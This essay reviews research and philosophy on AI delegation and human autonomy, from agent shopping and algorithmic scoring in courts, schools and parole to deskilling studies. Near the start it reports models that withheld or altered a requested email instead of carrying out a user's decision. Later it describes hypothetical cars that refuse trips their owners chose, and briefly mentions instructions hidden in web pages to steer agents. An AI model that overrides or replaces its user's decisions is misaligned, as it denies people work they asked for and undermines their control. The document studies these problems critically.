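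Thirty-four of the 45 said afterwards that they wanted a suspension, so the assistant did not necessarily overrule all 45. Even among the 60 people with an obedient assistant, 26 went back to wanting a suspension. But the other 11 of the 45 had sent a suspension letter and then said they wanted to cancel. Nothing real was at stake, and participants could ask for changes to the letter but could not edit it themselves, so people may be more careful with their own money.

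The same paper shows that real models can behave like the scripted one. The researcher had six models discuss a stock market listing with a simulated founder. At the end, the founder decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses cleanly carried out that decision. Another 36 contained an email announcing a pause or delay instead, and in the other 45 the model withheld the email. An approval step lets users catch such a substitution only if they read what they are approving.

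### Small choices that add up

Prunkl's argument covers one delegation at a time, but Danaher worries about what happens when there are many. He borrows the idea of *micro-domination* from Tom O'Shea, who used it to describe the lives of some people with disabilities. Someone who needs help to get up, eat, use the bathroom and go outside depends on other people's goodwill all day. The people who help her can impose arbitrary decisions on her. Each decision is too minor to contest in a court or tribunal, but together they have a major effect on her life.

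Danaher thinks something similar can happen to people who use software to choose their route, their news, their next film and whom to talk to online. They may not notice it while they behave as the software expects. He cites Janet Vertesi, an expert on big data, who tried to hide her pregnancy from online marketers. She had to keep it off social media and avoid using a credit card for anything related to it. Her precautions made her look like a possible criminal.

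Small mistakes add up when an agent makes choices for its user. Suppose, using invented figures, that it makes 20 small choices a day and gets 1 in 20 wrong. That is one mistake a day, or about 365 a year. It might buy a more expensive coffee, book a slower train or decline an invitation the user would have accepted. A mistake like the coffee is too minor to take to court, and if she spent ten minutes complaining about each one, she would spend about 61 hours a year on complaints.

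Mistakes alone do not amount to domination. If they are random and the user can correct or dismiss the agent, she just has an unreliable assistant. An agent that never made a mistake could still leave her dominated, as Ruth's might. The example shows how hard such domination would be to detect. A company that tilted one choice a day in its own favour could leave a record much like that of an agent that made one random mistake a day. To tell them apart, the user would have to examine months of choices together, or compare hers with other people's.

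Danaher takes seriously the objection that these threats to autonomy are not new. The Catholic Church once shaped the choices of many Europeans every day of their lives, and he doubts that technology companies pose a new threat by concentrating power. But he thinks the speed and reach of software make a difference, because people are used to interference slow enough to notice and resist.

It is not obvious which choices people should keep. Gal asks whether someone writing her own life story could make the major decisions herself and delegate the rest. On that view, she should choose her career and let an agent buy the groceries. Danaher's advice is almost the opposite. He thinks help is most worthwhile when a goal is important and there are thousands of options, and that people who use a tool for something trivial and easy risk their independence for very little. The two suggestions are easier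 to reconcile if we separate searching from choosing. OpenAI says a dot can watch for apartments that match a user's budget and preferences. The user could let it search thousands of listings and still decide where to live.

### Serving the maker as well as the user

John presumably doesn't care which brand of tea Sarah drinks, but the company behind an agent might. Danaher says algorithmic tools are "theirs" as well as ours, because companies keep monitoring and updating them after people adopt them, and often share the data with others. Users become more trusting as they grow comfortable handing over choices, and companies can abuse that trust.

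Letting the user make the final choice may not solve this. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, asked people to choose from lists of lotteries. One algorithm selected and ordered the lotteries to suit each person's previously measured tolerance for risk. Another also gave weight to the platform's objective. With both algorithms, people were more likely to choose items near the top of the list. This habit is sensible when the list serves only the user, but it can work against them when the list also serves the platform. A shopper who approves the first kettle her agent suggests runs a similar risk.

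*Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta has promised to keep Muse conversations away from advertising. Keeping that promise would remove one important conflict of interest, but an agent's maker could also profit by steering purchases. Outsiders may try to steer an agent too, for example by hiding instructions in web pages. Xcelcor notes that OpenAI's protections against such instructions reduce the risk but don't remove it.

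The obvious remedy is to choose an agent whose maker has nothing to gain from the purchase, but shops may block such agents. According to *Consumer Agents*, businesses have long used lawsuits and technical barriers to keep out independent shopping tools, and Amazon and other companies are now doing the same to customers who shop with ChatGPT and other agents. Some businesses may have legitimate worries about security, but a customer who can use only the shop's own assistant has less choice about whom to trust.

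Prunkl could accept all of this, because her conclusion would hold even if most agents on the market served their makers first. But users would then learn little from it about the agents they can get.

### How delegation can support autonomy

The case for delegation starts with the number of options people face. The psychologist Barry Schwartz argued that too much choice can leave people unable to decide, a problem he called the "paradox of choice". Danaher describes the evidence as mixed, since some experiments suggest a significant effect and others a more modest one. Even a large effect would mainly support tools that narrow the options, such as one that gives a shopper overwhelmed by 60 kettles a shortlist and leaves the final choice to her.

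Delegation can also free people's attention. OpenAI promises users more time and attention for what they care about, and Ortutay quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, making a similar promise about personal agents. Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* gives the example of a coffee machine, which lets its owner make coffee without thinking about grinding beans. The essay distinguishes among technologies that augment people's abilities, arrange their options, simulate their judgement, and replace it. It treats replacement as the most troubling, but notes that a pilot who switches on the autopilot still supervises the flight. Similarly, someone who sets an agent's rules and reviews unusual cases has moved her decisions earlier without giving them all up.

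One reservation about delegating decisions is that people may need to practise making choices to stay good at it. *Algorithmic Challenges to Autonomous Choice* (Gal, 2018) describes a conflict between efficiently satisfying short-term preferences and keeping the ability to form preferences over the long term. It also matters how people use the time they save. If Muse saves a man an hour of errands and he spends it watching quarrels on Instagram, Meta gains an hour of his attention, but it is hard to say whether he gains any autonomy.

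The strongest support may come from tools that hold people to their own plans. Danaher's examples include a distraction blocker and Pavlok, a bracelet that gives its wearer an electric shock for breaking a commitment. Reijula and Hertwig (2020) defend a gentler approach called *self-nudging*, in which people rearrange their surroundings to make it easier to do what they want, for example by removing tempting options. They see it as a way for people to govern themselves and settle conflicts between their goals. A person who asks her agent to hide food-delivery offers after ten at night has fewer options, but she has decided which of her conflicting wishes to follow.

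These tools create a difficulty for Floridi and Cowls, because a commitment that people can cancel instantly may be useless when they are tempted, but one they can never cancel would hold them to a plan they might come to reject for good reasons. Fennell, writing in the University of Chicago Law Review, looks for a middle way in flexible commitments. She cites research suggesting that dividing up resources can restrain people's consumption even when they are free to break the divisions. An agent could use the same idea by making its user wait until morning before it lifts the ban on late-night food, which would give the user time to reconsider while leaving the final decision to her.

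### The "happy slaves" of a wiser machine

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that delegation could end in disaster even if the machine served its users perfectly. He imagines an artificial general intelligence (AI that can perform a wide range of human tasks independently) that is far more intelligent than people and acts in humanity's best interests. Nobody is being cheated in this scenario, so the objection about the machine's maker doesn't apply.

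His argument rests on four assumptions. The first is that people have free will and autonomy, and that no reward can make up for losing them. The second is that AI will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks. The third is that people will hand over more and more decisions until it becomes illogical to make their own, because the results would be worse. The fourth is that institutions will come to prefer the machines' decisions and resist human ones. He concludes that people will then have to choose between freedom with a worse life and comfort as "happy slaves".

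The phrase recalls defenders of American slavery, who claimed that slaves were happy. Krook answers them with Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. His account shows how badly observers can misread other people's feelings, but it doesn't mean that someone who is glad to let an AI plan her dinners is secretly miserable. The comparison also omits that slaves did not choose their condition and could not simply leave it.

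Krook's assumptions are also in tension. If nothing can compensate for lost autonomy, it is not illogical to decide for oneself and accept a worse result. People already do this when they choose their own furniture, and Gal suggests that in choosing a partner or voting, the act of choosing may matter more than getting the best outcome. Krook could reply that he is predicting what people will do, whether or not it is wise. He notes that Tinder is testing a service in which AI selects matches so that users no longer swipe through profiles. This makes the prediction more plausible, but many people would say that a few good matches do compensate them for giving up the swiping. The assumption that nothing can compensate for lost autonomy is much easier to accept about a whole life than about a single task.

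Krook considers the objection that outsourcing decisions is a good thing, using the example of self-driving cars. He cites insurance data in which Waymo's driverless cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. A difference that large makes it reasonable to ask whether people should still drive. Krook then imagines a car programmed to prevent harm that refuses to take its owner to her best friend's birthday party on a rainy night.

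The owner wanted the car to take her to the party, but it decided whether she could go, a decision she had never delegated. Krook's assumption about institutions matters most here, because Prunkl's argument covers only voluntary delegation. If insurers or courts began to treat human judgement as negligence, people might have to obey machines they had once been free to ignore. Krook compares this future to a conservatorship, such as the one the singer Britney Spears lived under from 2008 to 2021. In a conservatorship, a judge gives a guardian authority over another person's money and life choices, and can do so without that person's consent, however kind the guardian may be.

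## Decisions machines make about people who did not ask

A judge who imposes a conservatorship has to consider one person at a time, but scoring software lets an institution judge thousands of people by a single rule. It combines facts about a person, such as past arrests or late payments, into a score that predicts how they will behave or rates how well they have done. Based on the score, the institution may then decide to refuse them a loan, fire them or give them a longer sentence.

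Officials can keep more or less control over such a system. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher borrows a distinction from the debate about military drones. With a human *in the loop*, the machine acts only when a person tells it to. With a human *on the loop*, it acts by itself, but a person can override it. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody oversees it. A tax agency could use software in any of these ways to choose whom to audit.

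A human in the loop may add very little to a machine's decision. In *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, Rubel, Castro and Pham describe Carmen Arroyo, who wanted her son Mikhail to move in with her after an accident left him unable to speak, walk or care for himself. The manager of her apartment complex screened him with CrimSAFE, which reported a disqualifying criminal record but gave no date, charge or outcome. Mikhail had never been convicted of anything, but the manager turned him down without any details of the supposed record to weigh.

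Errors can also follow a person from one institution to the next. The Red Cross rejected Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, for a job after the screening company ChoicePoint confused her with an Illinois woman of the same name who had faced drug charges. ChoicePoint said it could not alter its sources, so the next employer to order an instant report would have seen the same charges. Taylor then found at least ten other companies with inaccurate reports about her. Credit scores can stigmatise people unfairly too. Danaher notes that the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale want regulators to oversee the algorithms behind these scores.

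### Sentencing and dismissal by score

Three disputes in American courts and schools show how far a person can contest a machine's decision. *Some Cases, Some Ground Clearing* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) describes the first, which concerns Eric Loomis. Wisconsin charged him with five crimes after a drive-by shooting in 2013. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge ordered a report that included a risk assessment by COMPAS, a program that uses a defendant's criminal record, work, housing and answers to a questionnaire to predict whether he will miss court or reoffend. It rated Loomis a high risk on every scale. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, warned against using it to set sentences, and the report repeated the warning. The prosecutor still urged the judge to use the scores. The judge referred to them and sentenced Loomis in the maximum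 range.

Loomis could check most of the information behind his score, which came from his record and his own answers, but not how COMPAS combined it, because Northpointe's formula was proprietary. Nobody had tested the program's accuracy in Wisconsin. The state's Supreme Court held that checking the inputs was enough, and it allowed judges to keep using COMPAS as long as the reports carried warnings about its limits.

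Teachers in Houston could contest even less. From 2012 the school district used a program called EVAAS, which estimates how much each teacher has contributed to students' progress on annual standardized tests. The district aimed to "exit" 85% of the teachers whom EVAAS rated ineffective, and in the first three years it removed 20% to 25% of them solely because of their scores. SAS, the developer, kept the formula secret even from the district. This is an example of the unchecked power over users that Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, calls domination. The district refused to correct clerical errors that came to light. Each score depended on all the others, so one correction meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district and perhaps changing everyone else's results. A federal court found the system rational enough to be lawful in principle, but accepted the teachers' procedural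 complaint because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right.

Washington, DC, used a similar measure as a large part of IMPACT, its teacher assessment. According to *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2020), the city fired roughly the lowest-scoring 2% of teachers in 2010 and the lowest 5% in 2011. Alyson Perschke, a fourth-grade teacher, did so well in classroom observations that her evaluators asked to film her as an example to others, but her students' test results pulled her overall rating down to average. She wrote to the schools chancellor that such measures were "unreliable and insubstantial", but the formula did not take her defence of her teaching into account. She had good grounds for her complaint, since the American Statistical Association warns that teachers account for only about 1% to 14% of the variation in test scores.

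### The Reasonable Endorsement Test

Rubel and colleagues think all three systems fail a moral test they call the *Reasonable Endorsement Test*, which permits an action only if it fits principles that each person subject to it could reasonably endorse. People don't have to like the result. A teacher can endorse a rule under which ineffective teachers lose their jobs, even if she turns out to be one, because she values education or because the rule is a fair term of cooperation. An action that passes the test may still be open to other objections.

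Whether people could endorse a scoring system depends on how reliable it is, whether it scores people on things they are responsible for, how much is at stake, and whether it burdens some groups more than others.

Researchers associated with Northpointe found that COMPAS, the system used in Loomis, was accurate in about 68% of cases, so it was wrong in nearly a third. Its questionnaire covers things Loomis could not control and so was not responsible for, including how old he was when his parents separated, whether a parent had a drug or alcohol problem, and whether a brother or sister was ever in jail. The stakes were as high as they could be, since prison is the harshest punishment Wisconsin can impose. COMPAS also wrongly predicts reoffending at a higher rate among Black defendants. This did not count against Loomis, who is white, but the test requires that *everyone* subject to the system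 could endorse it, and a Black defendant would have good reason not to.

The point about stakes is the most persuasive of the four. It explains why a defendant might accept COMPAS for its intended purposes, such as choosing a drug treatment programme, but reject it as a reason for more years in prison. The point about reliability needs a comparison with judges, because a defendant who rejects a score that is right 68% of the time still has to face a judge, whose unaided predictions might be worse. As for responsibility, luck affects every sentence, since it helps determine who gets caught. Rubel and colleagues accept this, and claim only that a system becomes harder to endorse as it relies more on factors for which defendants are not responsible.

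### Why harm and bias don't explain the whole wrong

Loomis's sentence might well have been the same without COMPAS. He had a violent criminal history, and the judge concluded that he had driven the car during the shooting. Rubel and colleagues think he was wronged even if COMPAS neither lengthened his sentence nor subjected him to racial bias, because the court did not treat him as someone entitled to understand and answer the case against him.

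Rubel and colleagues distinguish two abilities that secrecy can damage. *Practical agency* is the ability to act on one's values. Loomis needed to know how COMPAS had produced his score to decide whether to appeal, on what grounds, and whether to campaign against the system. *Cognitive agency* is the ability to understand the important facts of one's life, even when nothing can change them. Thomas Hill, who devised the example of the Deferential Wife, argued that even a kind lie can wrong someone because it keeps her from understanding her own situation. Rubel and colleagues extend this to withheld information. A Houston teacher who learned how fragile her score was might not get her job back, but she would have less reason to believe that she had been bad at it.

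Taylor and Arroyo both suffered serious harm, but Taylor at least found out that her file contained a false drug charge, so she knew what she had to disprove, whereas Arroyo's family had no accusation to answer.

A judge who calls a defendant dangerous can't state exactly how much weight she gave each fact either. But she can give reasons, which a lawyer can dispute and a higher court can review. Loomis had that chance with the rest of the case against him, so how seriously he was wronged seems to depend on how much the score counted.

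### Does the argument need a theory of autonomy?

In *Algorithm Evaluation Without Autonomy*, Scott Hill agrees that these systems are bad but thinks the theory used to show this is contested and unnecessary. The theory combines a particular view of autonomy with *contractualism*, which judges actions by whether they fit principles that people could agree on.

He attacks the contractualist part with a story. After a nuclear war, an AI takes good care of the few survivors, but it will torture and kill them all if they ever agree on a moral principle. It is surely permissible for one survivor to hug another, yet the survivors could not reasonably all endorse a principle that permits hugging, because their agreement would kill them. So an act can be right even if not everyone could reasonably endorse a principle that permits it.

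Rubel and colleagues could answer that the survivors have a reason to avoid agreeing, but no objection to hugs, and that only objections to the act itself should count. They would then have to say which reasons count, and they leave much of that open. But Hill doesn't think the counterexample undermines their verdicts. He points out that general relativity fails for very small objects, yet astronomers can still use it to predict the movements of large ones.

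His more damaging objection is that the four factors explain what is wrong in these cases without relying on contractualism. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, will also oppose sending people to prison on the basis of unreliable scores, and a virtue ethicist will not consider it virtuous. Hill therefore proposes a *Convergence Test*, under which a use of an algorithm is wrong if every plausible moral theory and common sense agree that it is. This would let people who reject contractualism accept the conclusions about COMPAS and the teachers.

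Rubel and colleagues anticipated some of this. They call the value of autonomy a "rock-bottom assumption" and concede that their book probably won't persuade anyone who rejects it. They also ask critics to show that another principle explains the cases better. They would probably reply to Hill that theories can agree that a practice is wrong and still miss part of what makes it wrong. A consequentialist can condemn COMPAS as a general practice, but if it made no difference to Loomis's sentence, she will find it harder to explain how using it wronged him.

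More accurate software would widen the disagreement. If a score predicted crime with 99% accuracy entirely from facts about people's childhoods, some consequentialists would welcome it, while Rubel and colleagues would still object that nobody is responsible for his childhood. The Convergence Test would then give no answer. But for COMPAS as Loomis encountered it, Hill seems right that the case against using it in sentencing does not need a theory of autonomy.

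### The threat of algocracy

Danaher is concerned with the public as well as the person whom a system judges. He uses *algocracy* for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so constrain how people can take part. His argument is short:

1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to participate in it and understand it.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits how far they can do so.
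3. So reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher models his argument on David Estlund's argument about *epistocracy*, or rule by those who know best. Estlund holds that experts have no right to rule other people without reasons those people can understand, even if the experts would make better decisions. Danaher thinks that both good results and fair procedures contribute to legitimacy, so efficient software cannot make up for every loss of understanding. This worry differs from the one about privacy, because a citizen could know exactly what data a tax agency holds on her, and have agreed to its use, but still be unable to follow how the agency's software picked her for an audit.

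Danaher says she must be able to examine and challenge the factors the software uses. Knowing only that it looks for likely tax evaders is not enough, though she doesn't need every technical detail. He sees three obstacles to building systems that allow this. Companies and governments keep algorithms secret, machine learning can produce rules that even programmers can't interpret, and new programs build on older ones until hardly anyone can follow the whole. Secrecy was the obstacle with COMPAS and EVAAS, and legislators could remove it if they were willing to confront the companies. The other two obstacles would be harder to remove through legislation.

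One response is *resistance*, blocking or dismantling such systems. Danaher doubts this is practical, because data-gathering technology is everywhere and people often don't notice it. He also doubts it is desirable. Understaffed tax agencies can catch more evasion with software, and the legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias. Danaher adds that programmers can build the same biases into software, but he thinks careful programmers may be able to reduce them.

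The alternative is *accommodation*, which keeps the algorithms but tries to keep people involved. Danaher considers four versions:

- Human review, which some laws already require, fails if the reviewer can't interpret the system. If only experts can, citizens have to trust the experts, and the result is epistocracy.
- Drugs or implants that improve human thinking would have to take people far beyond present human abilities to let them follow the most complex systems.
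- Citizens could record officials as officials record them, but recordings don't explain an algorithm's reasoning.
- Personal AI helpers could explain other algorithms, but people would depend on whoever made the helper and might simply defer to it.

The last idea is less speculative than the others because many people now have an AI assistant. It would have done little for Arroyo, because an assistant can't explain a criminal record that the screening company doesn't disclose. Danaher suspects that some combination of human review and enhancement has the best chance, but he is not optimistic.

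Volkov (2025) objects in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* that opacity makes government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of the duties owed to the public. Algorithms don't seem to have such duties in the relevant sense, so he thinks critics of algocracy need a different argument. His objection is strongest for a hypothetical government run entirely by software. It is weaker for the Wisconsin and Houston cases, where a court and a school district made the decisions and had duties to the people they judged.

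### A parole hearing cancelled by a score

Louisiana has gone further than Wisconsin and uses a risk score to decide who gets a parole hearing. In April 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported the case of Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair and was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug crimes. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment. Two months before his hearing, prison officials wrote to him that he was no longer eligible. A program called TIGER had rated him a moderate risk, and under a 2024 law only prisoners with a low rating can go before the parole board.

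Researchers at Louisiana State University and the state corrections department had built TIGER to identify which prisoners needed counselling or training. Its factors include work history, age at first arrest and earlier parole violations, but nothing a prisoner has done to reform himself in prison. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, were rated moderate or high risk, although not all would otherwise have been eligible for parole. Between August and mid-December 2024, the state cancelled at least 70 parole hearings because of risk scores.

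Alonzo Allen had the same score as Alexander and a similar record, but his hearing took place in 2021. A board member asked him, "Is it possible that this instrument might be wrong?", a question Alexander never got to answer. Allen said it was possible, his warden praised his efforts, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later, he was sober, worked full time as a truck driver and had kept to the terms of his parole. Allen's success doesn't show that Alexander would have done as well.

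The Reasonable Endorsement Test explains part of what went wrong. The 2024 law raised the stakes of a tool meant for rehabilitation, much as the judge in Loomis's case did. The test's point about responsibility fits less well, because Alexander was responsible for some of what counted against him, such as breaking parole decades earlier by drinking and staying out after curfew. His strongest complaint is that he could no longer show that he had changed, which is closer to Danaher's worry about participation.

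Elected lawmakers passed the law, and its author, State Senator Patrick McMath, said it would make the system more efficient by helping the board reach the most deserving prisoners. But The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that officials who object and judges who block orders protect people from hasty or tyrannical uses of power, even by elected governments. A board member who doubts a score can provide that protection only if the prisoner is allowed to appear before the board.

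Scores can also help prisoners. LSU describes Theortric Givens, who left prison after 44 years partly because TIGER rated him a low risk. The law has not ended parole for people already in prison. The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) records that the board granted parole in 114 of 391 cases in 2025, up from 71 of 343 in 2024. But those figures leave out everyone whose score kept them from a hearing. Some of those prisoners will go free anyway, because state law requires their release once they have earned enough time off for good behaviour. The board has begun reviewing their files to decide what supervision they need, so it may help set release terms for people it could not consider for parole.

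### Overriding people for their own good

Louisiana's officials defended the law as protecting the public, and nobody claimed that it was good for Alexander. *Paternalism*, by contrast, overrides people for their own sake. Rubel and colleagues say it is an affront because it replaces a person's agency with someone else's out of distrust.

Suppose a woman is driving alone on an empty mountain road at night. Her car detects that she is tired, pulls over and refuses to move for an hour. She knows she is tired, but her father is in hospital and she wants to reach him before morning. Suppose also that the car is right about the danger, treats all drivers alike and displays a full explanation. The complaints about COMPAS's accuracy, bias and secrecy don't apply here, but she still has a complaint, because it was up to her to decide whether seeing her father was worth the risk.

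Changing the details can remove that complaint. On a busy road, the car could stop her to protect other people. If she had told it last week never to let her drive when tired, it would be carrying out her decision. If she had fallen asleep at the wheel, there would be no choice for it to override. And if it braked for ice she hadn't seen, it would be doing what she wanted.

A car can't distrust anyone, so any distrust must come from the manufacturer or lawmakers who decided that no driver's reasons could count. They might reply that a rule for everybody insults nobody in particular and saves lives. If it saves enough lives, it may be justified. But the rule can't respond to what the driver says. A worried friend who took her keys could hear about her father and give them back, or offer to drive.

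## Whether relying on machines weakens a person's judgement

If cars decide for years when their drivers are too tired to go on, the drivers may get worse at noticing it themselves. They would then lose some autonomy even if the cars were always right and nobody minded obeying them. Ruth, whose assistant makes all her choices, runs the same risk on a larger scale. Christman could not object to her arrangement as long as she stayed competent, but she may lose that competence after ten years without making her own choices.

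### The argument from practice

The worry rests on a short argument:

1. Autonomy requires competence, because people who cannot understand their situation, weigh their options and carry out a plan cannot act on their values.
2. People need practice to gain competence and to keep it.
3. People who rely on a machine for some kind of judgement get less practice at it.
4. So relying on machines tends to reduce competence, and autonomy with it.

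Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) accept the first premise in the *International AI Safety Report*. They treat competence as the basis of both authenticity and agency, because people need it to judge their own reasons and to carry out their choices.

The second premise goes back to Aristotle, who held that people become builders by building and become just by acting justly. He thought a young person could be good at geometry but could not yet have practical wisdom, the ability to judge what to do in a particular situation, because this ability comes only with experience.

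In 2015 the philosopher Shannon Vallor applied this idea to technology. Sociologists had used "deskilling" to describe how machinists and craftsmen lost skills when factories automated their work. Vallor argued that technology could also cause *moral deskilling* by taking over tasks through which people learn to treat each other well. For example, a son who leaves his ill father's care to a robot avoids some difficult work but also gets less practice at being patient.

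Vallor thought that technology could improve moral skills too, and some evidence now supports this. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI system assessed and guided them. They improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures, a large effect.

Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman extended the argument to everyday decisions in 2022. Machine learning now replaces many routine judgements, such as who should get credit, and they argue that people develop practical wisdom by making such judgements. If they are right, people who followed Gal's suggestion of making the major decisions in their lives and delegating the rest would have little training for the major ones.

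The third premise is the easiest to doubt, because it depends on how people use the machine. A doctor who makes her own diagnosis before looking at the software's gets as much practice as she would without it, and she also gets some feedback.

### Competence and values within a profession

A person can lose autonomy in one part of life and keep it elsewhere. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) therefore examines *domain-specific autonomy*, the capacity for self-governed action within a field of skill or expertise. The paper argues that AI advice puts two parts of this capacity at risk. *Skilled competence* is the ability to make informed judgements in the field. *Authentic value-formation* is the ability to develop professional values of one's own, such as a radiologist's view of how many needless tests are worth ordering to catch one more cancer.

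Opaque advice harms competence because it shows no sign of being wrong. A gardener can see that a shovel is broken, and a radiologist knows that a scan will be inaccurate if the patient doesn't hold their breath. An AI system may give a wrong answer that looks like a right one, sometimes with high confidence, so the user can't tell when to rely on the system and when to stop and think.

One of their examples is NarxCare, a system that predicts whether a patient who requests opioids may be addicted. It screens the patient's whole history of buying medication, which can include painkillers for a pet. A doctor who saw only the resulting warning could not know that a sick dog's painkillers had caused it. She would be less competent while using the system, even though she had kept her skill, because she would lack the information she needs to apply it.

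Deskilling happens more slowly. Buijsman and colleagues cite research in which auditors who had worked mainly with support software were worse at auditing tasks than others with similar experience. They also worry that professionals will lose confidence in their unaided judgement and so fail to override bad advice. Lower confidence isn't always harmful, though, because a doctor may trust herself less after correctly recognising that the software is better than she is.

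Values can change without the professional noticing. Christman's test depends on how people would react if they learned how their values had formed, and Buijsman and colleagues add that people must at least be able to become aware of the change. They consider an unnoticed change in values a greater danger than a loss of competence. Competence may return once the AI is gone, but someone whose values have shifted may not know which ones to go back to.

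The evidence for this danger is thinner. In an experiment by Vicente and Matute, people who had classified medical images with help from a biased AI system kept making more errors than other participants when they later worked alone. But the researchers followed this bias for only one further task, and misreading images does not show that anyone's values changed.

### The endoscopists

To support the practice argument, a study has to show deskilling, a lasting decline in how well people perform without the tool. Mistakes made while using the tool are not enough, because a doctor who accepts a wrong suggestion may do as well as ever once the software is off.

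The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI software to detect adenomas in late 2021, and from then on the date of an examination determined whether the software was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before and after the software was introduced. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

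Lost skill is only one possible explanation for a fall of a fifth in three months. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many examinations as before. The later patients were slightly younger, and more of them were men. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for every possible difference between the earlier and later patients. They also did not know how long the doctors had spent looking, so the doctors may have hurried because they were busier.

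The examinations with AI give a further reason for doubt. In the later period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found without it in the earlier period, though that difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse. But if the later patients had fewer adenomas, detection rates in that period would be lower both with and without AI.

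*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports another objection, that neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly. The drop in adenomas per examination, from 0.54 to 0.43, only narrowly missed significance, so that part of the objection is weaker than it sounds. The objection is stronger for advanced adenomas, because that figure hardly changed.

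A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors for longer. They performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies in the first phase, 26.7% in the second and 27.2% in the third. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no detectable change in either group between the first phase and the last. This doesn't rule out a modest loss, because the less experienced doctors were still learning, which could hide a decline, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

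The two studies may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill, since a doctor who uses AI on Monday might look less carefully without it on Tuesday but still know how to look. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

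### Learning with an assistant

Researchers have run more trials on whether AI help keeps people from gaining a skill in the first place. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues recruited 1,222 people online for three randomised experiments. In the largest, people worked on 11 fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that already had the answers, and then everyone worked on three more alone. People given the assistant solved 71% of the last three, against 77% for the others. The gap was wider for reading comprehension, at 76% against 89%. In two of the three experiments, people given AI also skipped significantly more problems.

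The participants had access to AI for only 10 to 15 minutes and took the test immediately afterwards, so the experiments don't show a lasting loss. Their pay also did not depend on correct answers, and some may have stopped trying out of irritation at losing the AI.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the large fractions experiment, those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. Another 37 people had the assistant but said they didn't use it. They solved 89%, 12 points more than the control group, which also worked without AI. Probably the abler or keener participants chose to do without help, and a similar difference could partly explain why those who asked for answers did poorly. The groups had scored about equally on a pretest, but it had only three easy problems,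 so it could have missed differences in ability.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar pattern among software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. AI help did not save them significant time on average, and it left them worse at understanding, reading and debugging code. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), people who delegated to the AI scored lowest. The table compares this trial with three others that Fan reviews.

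| Trial | Participants | Results without AI, compared with people who had not used it |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues (2025) | About 1,000 high-school students practising mathematics | 17% lower exam scores after using an ordinary chatbot; no detectable loss after using one that gave hints |
| Barcaui (2025) | 120 undergraduates | 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later |
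| Contractor and Reyes (2026) | 211 people in supervised tests | 0.27 standard deviations higher, with most of the gain still there a week later |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 software developers | 17% lower on a quiz |

Bastani's trial is the best evidence that the type of help matters, because the researchers decided which students got hints. It may still have missed a small loss among the students who got them. Contractor and Reyes's result counts against any simple claim that AI prevents learning. The people who gained most in their trial had asked the assistant to explain concepts, though they too had chosen how to use it.

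Other trials have found no effect on learning or skill. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a programming experiment with 275 people in which two groups with AI did better on the exercise than the group without it, but learned about as much. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) mentions an experiment in which AI helped at the time and left no detectable loss of skill. It also cautions that the trials with worse results do not by themselves establish a lasting loss.

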